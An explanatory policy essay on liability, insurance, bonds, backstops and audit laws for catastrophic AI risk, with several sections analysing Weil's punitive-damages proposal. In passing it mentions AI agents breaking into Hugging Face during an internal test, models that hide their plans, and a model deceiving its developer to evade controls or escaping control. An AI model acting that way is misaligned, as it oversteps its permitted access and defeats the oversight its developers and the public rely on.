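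Weil isn't consistent about what CT means, though, and the size of the punitive damages depends heavily on it. He defines CT as expected harm, which gives punitive damages of $5 billion, but later in the same post he describes it as the harm the system has actually done. In the example, CT would then be $100 million and the punitive damages would fall to $50 million. The developer would expect to pay only $500,000 for a risk that costs society 100 times as much.

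Weil's clinical trial example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) has the same problem. In it, the AI system tricks 100 people into taking the risky drug, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion, so it awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages. The $2 billion total is right if the trial was certain to go wrong. If it had only a 10% chance of going wrong, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million, and the total would need to be $20 billion to meet Weil's stated aim that developers should expect to pay for roughly all the harm they expect to cause.

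### Why does the formula weigh some injuries more heavily?

The last part of the formula directs the money towards accidents that resemble the catastrophe. Suppose the 1% chance of an incident consists of a 0.5% chance that the agent hacks into other companies' systems and a 0.5% chance that it gives bad advice about electrical repairs. Either would cost $100 million. Precautions against hacking would do a lot to prevent the catastrophe, so their measure is 0.9, while precautions against bad advice would do little, so theirs is 0.1, which makes the average 0.5.

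The victims of hacking would then share $9 billion in punitive damages, and the victims of bad advice $1 billion. The developer would still expect to pay $50 million in total, but $45 million of that would come from the danger of hacking.

Under the formula, a developer also gains little from preventing only the visible accidents. If the developer in the single-incident example halves the chance of the incident without making the catastrophe any less likely, CT halves and the punitive damages double to $10 billion. The expected punitive bill stays at $50 million, so the developer saves only $500,000 in compensation. Halving the chance of catastrophe instead would save it $25 million.

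Weil acknowledges one exception. A developer that eliminates small accidents entirely will never pay punitive damages, however dangerous its system remains.

### Would American law allow a 50-to-1 award?

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that most victims of AI accidents couldn't prove either. He wants courts to drop this requirement when a risk is uninsurable, so that even a careful developer would owe punitive damages. He argues that state courts and legislatures both have the power to do this. Some developers might owe punitive damages even under the existing standard. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk them if it released a dangerous model and then told the jury it had been unable to reduce the danger.

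The size of the award is a harder problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It set no fixed limit, but said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Court added that when the compensation is already substantial, punitive damages equal to it might be the most a jury can award.

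A multiple of 50 is far outside that guidance. If a court cut the award to nine times the compensation, the victims in the example would get $900 million in punitive damages. The developer would expect to pay $9 million, less than a fifth of the catastrophe's expected cost. If the court allowed punitive damages only equal to the compensation, the developer would expect to pay $1 million.

Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, and the Supreme Court has said that judges may consider potential harm as well as actual harm. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone at risk from the catastrophes Weil describes is outside the lawsuit. A state legislature can abolish the recklessness requirement but can't override the Court's interpretation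 of the Constitution, so this restriction may be the proposal's most serious legal weakness.

### Who would estimate the catastrophe?

The award is proportional to the estimated chance of catastrophe, so a tenfold change in the estimate changes the award tenfold.

| Estimated chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe | Expected cost | Punitive damages after a $100 million incident | Multiple of compensation |
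|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $5 million | $500 million | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 million | $5 billion | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 million | $50 billion | 500 |

The dollar value assigned to the catastrophe matters just as much. At $1 million a life, human extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would lead to an award of $800 billion.

Weil suggests that juries rely on organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research. For each route to disaster, testers would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system could take it, and another to estimate the chance that it would if it could. If there is a 1% chance that an agent can design a deadly virus, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would do so if it could, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000,000. Adding up the combined chances for all the routes gives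 a minimum estimate of the total risk, because the testers may have missed some routes.

Testing can't establish probabilities this small. If an agent behaves well in all 10,000 trials, the chance of disaster could still be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. The award would be $50 billion at the first probability and $500 million at the second, and each side could find a respectable expert to support its figure.

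Weil reasonably replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger. He adds that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. But his rules remove much of that advantage, since the jury has to judge the risk as it looked when the company trained or deployed the system, using what the company knew or should have known. The accident can help experts decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, but it mustn't raise their estimates.

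A regulator can also manage with a much rougher estimate than a jury, which has to settle on a figure for the catastrophe's expected cost. If a secure test environment costs $1 million and would halve the risk, it is worth requiring whether that expected cost is $5 million or $500 million.

The proposal would create work for testers, since both sides would need them in court and developers would want to reduce the risk beforehand. But it could also discourage some testing. Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives companies a reason not to investigate their products, because a record of known dangers helps claimants. If a developer's own tests pointed to a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, claimants could use the results as evidence for a $50 billion award. Weil's rule partly deals with this by counting what the company should have known, but it is hard to prove what a test would have found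 if nobody ran it.

### Could the company pay?

Anthropic, with roughly $250 billion of assets, could pay $5 billion or even $50 billion, but not $800 billion. A start-up with $100 million of assets would lose everything paying the $100 million compensation in the example, so the threat of punitive damages would give it no extra incentive to take care.

Punitive damages also grow as warning accidents become rarer. If the agent's chance of causing the $100 million incident were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the damages would have to be $500 billion, twice Anthropic's assets. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that cause fairly frequent small accidents. Weil would also make developers carry insurance, so they bear some of the cost before anything goes wrong.

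As in the earlier example of the $1 trillion company, a negligence rule can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion of assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and must choose among three levels of safety.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining chance of the harm | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability |
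|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced one if a court would accept that as reasonable care, because its total cost would then be only $50 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive regime, which is by far the best for society. But by his own numbers that incentive isn't enough, because the comprehensive regime costs $200 million whatever the court decides, while the basic one costs the developer at most $60 million.

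Weil's punitive damages could succeed here where both ordinary rules fail. Suppose the chance of a near miss is 10% under any of the regimes. With basic safety, the expected cost of the $200 billion harm is $2 billion, so a near miss would bring a $20 billion award. The developer can pay only $5 billion of that, so its expected loss is $500 million. With comprehensive safety, the award would be $2 billion and the expected loss $200 million. The developer would save $300 million by spending an extra $190 million, so it would choose the comprehensive regime. But a court would have to be willing to bankrupt a company over an accident that may have done little damage.

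### Should liability lead or fill gaps?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would prefer regulation to be the main tool, with tort law filling gaps until Congress passes adequate rules and providing useful support afterwards. Two of the three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit. They argue that many victims will never find out that an AI system was involved, for example when a thief uses one to steal a bank password. Judges sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair. Cases can take years or decades, and most end in a settlement that creates no new law. Harms such as election interference may give nobody a good claim.

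Weil replied three months later that liability should be the centrepiece, mainly because regulators don't yet know which precautions to require, and developers who expect to pay damages have a reason to find out. Because courts are slow, Weil wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance, since companies change their behaviour in response to the liability they expect.

He is less convincing about why a tax on AI risk wouldn't work. He says governments can tax carbon dioxide because they know roughly how much harm each ton does, whereas the risk from a particular decision by an AI developer is much harder to see. But his punitive damages would require a jury to estimate that same risk.

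Weil also concedes that courts cannot hold companies liable for every harm they contribute to. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes an accident. Meta would have contributed to the accident, but no court would make it pay.

Two years later, Ramakrishnan has become more critical of strict liability. His main objection is that developers would pay for the harm their models do to other people without being rewarded for all the good the models do. Suppose a model helps doctors with difficult diagnoses and saves many lives, but sometimes makes a sensible suggestion that turns out to be wrong. If the developer had to pay for every resulting death, it might make the model refuse to answer. Weil would use subsidies to reward such benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't help, because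 the developer would keep it and still save money each time the model refused.

He prefers to strengthen negligence law. Under his proposal, if a model did something that would be a serious crime for a human, such as theft, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He still thinks liability is inadequate without regulation, partly because liability discourages developers from looking for dangers.

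The two sides are closer than this makes them sound, since Weil also wants legislation and his critics also want to keep tort law. They still disagree about how much anyone knows about the right precautions, which probably varies from one precaution to another. After the Hugging Face breach, a regulator could require developers to monitor their agents during tests, and no jury would have to put a dollar value on human extinction. Nobody could write an equally clear rule for detecting a model that hides its plans, so Weil's argument for making developers pay for the risk is much stronger there.

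### Has anyone adopted the idea?

No court or legislature appears to have adopted Weil's proposal for punitive damages. Strict liability has got further and is part of both the CLAIM Act, proposed in Congress, and the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's model bill for states.

The model bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to decide whether they are. The bill covers incidents that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years,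 including those caused by modified versions.

The bill exempts deployers and voids any contract term that would make them cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. This would affect OpenAI's business customers, who currently have to indemnify the company against some third-party claims.

But the bill leaves out the part of Weil's proposal that deals with uninsurable risk. It doesn't provide punitive damages for catastrophes that didn't happen, and it imposes strict liability only for very large disasters, so ordinary law would still apply to a near miss that injured ten people. The bill would give a large developer more reason to prevent a $2 billion disaster, whose damages it could pay, but no more reason to prevent human extinction.

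## Could compulsory insurance or shared liability cover losses that no company can pay?

Strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it has. To cover larger losses, legislators could require developers to buy insurance, make them pay for one another's disasters, or commit government money. The United States has tried all three with nuclear power.

### How does nuclear insurance work?

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants because they couldn't buy affordable insurance against a meltdown. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers. Trout and colleagues give the rough size of each layer, based on figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

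The owner of a nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $13 billion. They pay this share only after an accident, and with about 94 reactors in operation, they would owe at most roughly $140 million per reactor. That limit rises with inflation, so it is probably somewhat higher by now.

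The owners owe nothing beyond those two layers, which total about $13.5 billion. The Act commits Congress to review any larger accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public. Trout and colleagues describe this as a government layer, but Congress hasn't set aside money for it. After a $100 billion meltdown, victims would need Congress to vote for the other $86.5 billion.

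The Act also directs claims to the plant's owner, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Without this rule, an insurer that sold separate policies to the owner, the builder and the valve maker might have to pay on all three, so it would offer each less cover.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the private layer. It employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants, and it can add a surcharge to the premium based on their findings. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports.

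Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Its members must join an industry body that inspects plants. When one utility ignored warnings, this body took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and two senior executives lost their jobs as a result (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). The inspectors, however, had the support of a regulator that could shut a plant down.

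### Is the cap a subsidy?

The government has made a modest profit from the nuclear system, according to Trout and colleagues. But no American reactor accident has come close to using up the owners' layers of coverage. The owners still benefited from the government's protection beyond those layers, just as a homeowner benefits from fire insurance during 30 years without a fire.

Suppose each of the 94 reactors has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident. The expected cost above the cap is about $8 million a year for the whole industry. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is about $800 million a year. Taxpayers bear that cost if Congress would pay; otherwise, people living near the plants do. The cap is a subsidy either way, but its size depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

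Trout argues that a cap on liability needn't make companies less careful, because a cap well above a company's assets doesn't change its incentive to take care, especially if the law also requires it to carry insurance. He suggests that raising an AI developer's cap far beyond about $200 billion would make the developer do less AI development rather than take more care.

That was easier to accept in 2024. Anthropic now has roughly $250 billion of assets, so a $200 billion cap would protect about $50 billion of them. If a technology could cause a $10 trillion disaster, society might also want companies to do less with it.

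### Five schemes for AI

Five proposals would adapt parts of the nuclear system, or of other disaster insurance, to frontier AI.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who monitors | How high it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow insurance mandate | A specialised insurer, from developers' premiums | The insurer | About $2 billion or more for each developer |
| Shared residual liability | The developer responsible, then its rivals | The rivals | The industry's combined assets |
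| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Auditors who compile a safety index | $350 million to $500 million at first |
| Federal backstop | Insurers, then developers, then the government | Mainly insurers and developers | Whatever Congress promises |
| Government indemnity for a fee | The government, partly from developers' fees | Experts who estimate the risk | Whatever the government can pay |

### Compulsory cover for a few developers

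Trout would require insurance only from the few frontier developers, and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy of at least about $2 billion. The policy couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or failures that spread through widely used AI agents. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a captive insurer, because they would then be insuring themselves.

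Insurers told him that a few specialists might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects them to refuse limits much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. The largest developers could easily afford that if they could find a seller.

The government would therefore have to help create one. Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual, which could return any surplus to its members and borrow their engineers. If the developers refused, the government would force insurance companies to form a pool, probably at a higher price. In both cases a single insurer would specialise in AI catastrophes, without rival insurers copying its safety research.

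He rejects the more obvious rule, which would make many developers and deployers carry perhaps $100 million of cover for AI harms in general. Insurers would charge too little and do fairly little checking, as they tend to in a new market. They would also exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives. He accepts that a broad rule would push insurers to replace silent AI cover with explicit terms, but it would do little about the harms that developers have the weakest incentive to prevent.

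The narrow mandate's $2 billion is less than 1% of Anthropic's assets, so it would add almost nothing to what Anthropic's victims could collect. The mandate's main benefit would be inspections. A mutual with $2 billion at stake has good reason to check that a developer tests its agents in a secure environment, a precaution that might also prevent a $2 trillion disaster. But like any insurer, the mutual has no financial reason to limit losses above the $2 billion it covers.

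### Making rivals pay

Friedman, a law student when he wrote his proposal, wants frontier developers to have shared residual liability for catastrophes, much as reactor owners do. A developer that caused a catastrophe would normally pay until its money ran out, and the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He modeled the proposal on the guaranty associations that American states use to make surviving insurers cover claims against a bankrupt one.

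Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm. A safeguard that halved that chance would save society $150 million a year but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it if it cost $80 million a year. If four rivals had to share equally the $200 billion that the developer couldn't pay, the safeguard would also save each of them $25 million a year. The five developers would then save $150 million a year between them, the same as society, and could profitably buy the safeguard together.

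The rivals would first have to discover the danger and agree on how to split the cost. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, commit to common practices and hire outside auditors. But OpenAI's leaders failed to understand what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face breach, and a rival without access to OpenAI's systems would have had even less chance of understanding it. Each rival would also prefer the other three to pay for the monitoring.

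Riskier developers would owe larger shares. Friedman suggests estimating risk from a developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these measure a developer's size rather than its care. A developer that doubled its safety staff would owe the same share. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points to a similar fault in the fees the US government charged for protecting nuclear plants. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave owners no reason to run the plant more safely.

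Making the responsible developer pay first prevents most of the moral hazard, because that developer loses everything before its rivals pay anything. But Friedman would consider exceptions, such as sparing a developer on the verge of a major safety breakthrough. Any developer in trouble could claim to be close to one, and a developer that expected to be rescued would have less to fear. He also suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan, so the responsible developer would bear more of the cost.

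Shared liability could also work alongside ordinary insurance. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman explains that rivals would then pay only after the insurance had run out.

### Selling the risk to investors

Developers could instead raise the money from investors in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, similar to those insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets while the developer paid them a yearly return. If a predefined AI disaster happened, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage.

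The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the money each year and a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same rates, $100 billion of cover would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year.

Bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. Trout and colleagues estimate that bonds make up only about 0.5% of the market for cyber cover.

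The bond also has to define the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly, but the bond might pay out after a harmless incident or fail to pay after a real disaster. A trigger based on the whole industry's AI losses would avoid arguments over who was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful.

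Once a developer has sold the bonds, investors bear the covered losses, so the developer has less reason to prevent them. AI Frontiers therefore proposes tying the developer's bond payments to an independent safety index, which nobody has built yet. If a poor score raised the rate on $2 billion of bonds from 10% to 14%, the developer would pay an extra $80 million a year, which is a decent incentive.

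### Putting the government on top

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra cost, much as many now cover AI. The attacks caused $32.5 billion of insured losses, and insurers rushed to exclude terrorism or raise their prices. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport afterwards paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Some airlines and builders had to stop work because their lenders required insurance they could no longer get. A 2002 federal law brought insurers back by committing the government to share their largest terrorism losses.

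CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI. In its key judgments, it calls for one modelled on terrorism insurance, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers the layered system used for nuclear accidents. One reason is that Trout and colleagues consider the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

Under the recommendation, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next layer, in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would pay above that. CSIS credits these amounts to Trout and colleagues, but their $500 million and $13 billion figures are for nuclear power, and they call the proportions in their version for AI illustrative.

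CSIS proposes collecting data on AI incidents first and setting up the backstop last. It also wants Congress to define which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. A vague law could leave victims of AI failures waiting years for payment. The drug company Merck spent years fighting its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack because they disagreed about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied.

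A federal backstop could make AI developers less careful even if it never had to pay. CSIS argues that such a backstop would cost nothing, which may be true for the federal budget. Reduced care is a bigger concern for AI than for terrorism, because a landlord can do little to stop a terrorist, whereas a developer decides how to build and test its own models.

State-backed compensation also raises a fairness objection. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that it could leave the public to cover the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout answers that the public already carries this risk, because no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster, and that a government that will pay anyway may as well charge developers in advance.

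His 2024 proposal would do that. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover disasters too large for private insurance. If officials valued a disaster at $10 trillion and experts put the chance that the model would cause it at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million. Halving that chance would save the developer $50 million.

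The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects that several developers supported would get the most public money. Under his suggested matching formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no public money.

### Who would pay for a $100 billion loss?

Suppose there are five frontier developers, and one with $20 billion of assets causes $100 billion of damage. A federal backstop copies the nuclear cap, with $500 million of private insurance and a $20 billion pool that the five developers fund equally. For the nuclear column, assume that the owner responsible has a single reactor.

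| Who pays | Nuclear power | Shared residual liability | Nuclear-style AI backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0 | $0.5 billion |
| The company responsible | $0.14 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| The rest of the industry | $12.86 billion | $80 billion | $16 billion |
| The government, if it pays | $86.5 billion | $0 | $79.5 billion |

Trout's mandate would cover only $2 billion of this loss, and the first catastrophe bonds at most $500 million.

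The developer responsible fares much better under the backstop than under shared liability, because it pays $4 billion instead of losing everything. The difference is even larger for a developer as rich as Anthropic, which could pay the whole $100 billion itself. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, such a developer's expected damages are $100 million a year under ordinary law, while its expected contribution under the backstop would be $4 million, plus the cost of its insurance. Copying the nuclear cap would therefore weaken the incentive for the developers that damages can still deter. Congress could avoid this by using the developer's own assets before anyone else's, as Friedman normally would.

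Shared liability has a different weakness, because the other four developers might not have $80 billion after an AI disaster. Most electricity companies could keep selling power from their other plants after a meltdown, but AI developers' customers and investors might leave the whole industry at once. The other developers' income and share prices could then collapse just when they had to pay. Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output if businesses stopped using AI and insurers withdrew.

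### Can anyone price a disaster that hasn't happened?

Nuclear insurers also had few losses to learn from. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A leading government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

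This is good evidence that insurers with money at stake can beat an official estimate. But a damaged core doesn't always harm the public, and the insurers were pricing only the bottom layer of cover. Insurers don't offer substantially more cover today than in 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

Engineers can also estimate how often a pump will fail and trace what happens next, but nobody can do the same for a model that hides its plans. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they recognise but fail badly with those they haven't thought of, as they did before the attacks of September 2001. Insurers now know that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, so they could at least start to model that risk. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could help by sharing summary scores from classified tests of frontier models.

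To set the government's training fee, Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them for honest answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Suppose 40 out of 100 experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but the average prediction across all 100 was that only 25 would say so. That answer is more common than predicted, so the experts who gave it earn a reward. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it think it is, so an honest answer has the best chance of beating the prediction.

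The method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if those beliefs are wrong. If most experts sincerely believed the chance was 1 in 100,000 when it was really 1 in 1,000, the developer in the example would pay $100 million instead of $10 billion.

Bond prices have a similar problem. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they couldn't tell how great the danger was.

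### Would developers police one another or collude?

A mutual insurer and shared liability both require a handful of rival companies to cooperate on safety, and they could use the same meetings to discuss prices. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American competition law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Congress would need to write it narrowly enough to protect agreements to test models for deception without also protecting agreements to raise prices.

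If every frontier developer needed $2 billion of cover and only the mutual sold it, the existing developers could also decide who was allowed to compete with them. They could usefully refuse cover to a reckless start-up, but they could also set requirements that only they could afford.

Existing developers might also agree on too little safety. Under negligence law, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. If one member of the mutual adopts a better way to monitor its agents, victims of the other members can ask why those members didn't do the same, so the mutual may face more claims. Trout warns that a sole insurer could therefore gain by keeping standards low, which is one reason he prefers strict liability.

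Developers could also collude in the survey by reporting low risks. Trout proposes fining them for this, rewarding whistleblowers and making sure most of the experts are independent. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, so that honest answers would raise only its rivals' fees. This would help, but a few developers that answered similar questions every year might still learn to understate one another's risks.

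### Where the money runs out

If five developers each had Anthropic's $250 billion of assets, together they could pay $1.25 trillion, less than 8% of the pandemic's estimated cost to the United States. The federal government could borrow more, but only from lenders who expected the economy to recover. Even catastrophe bonds, which investors pay for in advance, would depend on finding a buyer for the assets that hold the investors' money.

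To compensate victims, somebody must also establish what happened, collect the money and pay it out. An AI system that disabled the banks could prevent this even if most people were still alive.

Trout acknowledges that human extinction would leave governments judgment-proof too, and the fair premium for covering it would still be zero.

But the government would collect the training fee before the model existed, so the fee could account for the risk of extinction. If each life is valued at $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would add $8 billion to the fee for a training run. The fee would then be a tax on risk rather than an insurance premium, because the government could not pay claims after an extinction.

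## Who could pay to prevent harms for which no one could ever sue?

Governments can make developers or taxpayers pay for safety before any harm occurs. They can charge a fee on training runs, require developers to hire auditors, refuse to license a dangerous model, or fund safety work from taxes. None of these measures depends on a victim who can sue, so all of them could create paid work on preventing human extinction.

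A developer will pay to follow a rule if breaking it would cost more. Suppose a $1 trillion company could adopt safeguards against extinction for $2 billion a year. The threat of damages gives it no reason to do so. But if a regulator had a 50% chance of noticing that the safeguards were missing, and would then block a model worth $20 billion in profit, the company would expect to lose $10 billion by leaving them out, so it would buy them. A $3 million fine would not be enough, because the expected loss would be only $1.5 million.

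### What Illinois will make developers buy

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This law is separate from SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would shield developers from the largest claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

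These developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control. Human extinction could meet that definition, so developers have to plan for a harm for which they could never owe damages.

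The plan must cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the developer must send the state summaries of their risks, normally every three months. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its plan and the Act's disclosure rules, and assesses its internal controls. But the Act sets no limit on how much risk a developer may take. A developer that mostly follows a demanding plan could therefore get a worse report than a rival that completely follows a vague one.

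Nobody accredits the auditors. The Act requires them to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier safety, and it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

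The penalties are small. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If its plan promises monitoring that costs $200 million a year, the fine gives it almost no reason to keep that promise. It can also avoid the fine by changing the plan and publishing its reasons.

Publicity may matter more. The developer has to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, so customers could learn from it that the promised monitoring didn't exist. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, but the Act doesn't affect victims' other legal rights, so they could use the report as evidence of negligence. That would strengthen the incentive to prevent harms that leave someone able to sue.

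The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach, because it injured nobody and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers. An auditor could still learn about such a breach from internal records, but perhaps months later.

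The audits may also never begin, because the FRONTIER Act, still under revision in Congress, could override state rules on outside audits. SB 315 lets developers comply with a federal law instead, if the state accepts that it is at least as strict.

### California will approve the checkers

California passed two laws in September 2026 that deal with the people who check AI systems. One, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system. The agency will consider their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and can suspend or remove them. But the law does not require developers to hire one.

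The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They can't audit systems they helped to design, and they must describe what they didn't check and keep their evidence for ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general. Registration doesn't mean that California has judged the auditor to be competent.

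The register could be expensive for small firms. In 2025 the state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). If fees paid for all of that and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Under the final law the agency could charge less, but taxpayers would cover the difference.

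A developer could use an organisation approved by California for its Illinois audit, since approval would be good evidence of competence. But California may not have approved any in time for the first audits, because Illinois's audit requirement starts on the date by which California has to publish its criteria.

| Rule | Who must buy | What the checker examines | Who approves the checker | What happens on failure |
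|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Whether the developer follows its safety plan and the disclosure rules | Nobody | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | The risks of an AI system | A state agency | The checker can lose its approval |
| California AB 1405, registration from 2029 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | Nobody, but auditors must register | The auditor can lose its registration |
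| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether the company's safety controls work | Nobody | No legal penalty |

### What developers have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have independent directors oversee the results.

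The outside auditor answers a more useful question under the accord than under the Illinois law, because controls can follow a published plan perfectly and still fail to stop an agent from hacking. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. One company could hire METR for six months and another a consultant for a week, and both could claim to have kept the promise. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which may reduce these differences.

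The accord leaves room for binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. The administration's Super Intelligence Force could recommend this when it reports in early 2027.

According to the Hindustan Times, David Sacks thinks insurance could give the accord some force in the meantime, because insurers could sometimes deny executives liability cover over safety problems reported under it. An executive with $50 million of her own might fear a $50 million claim far more than a $1 trillion company would. But an insurer can only refuse a claim that somebody has brought. The threat might work for an accident that wipes out a tenth of the company's share price and leads shareholders to sue, but it does nothing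 to prevent extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

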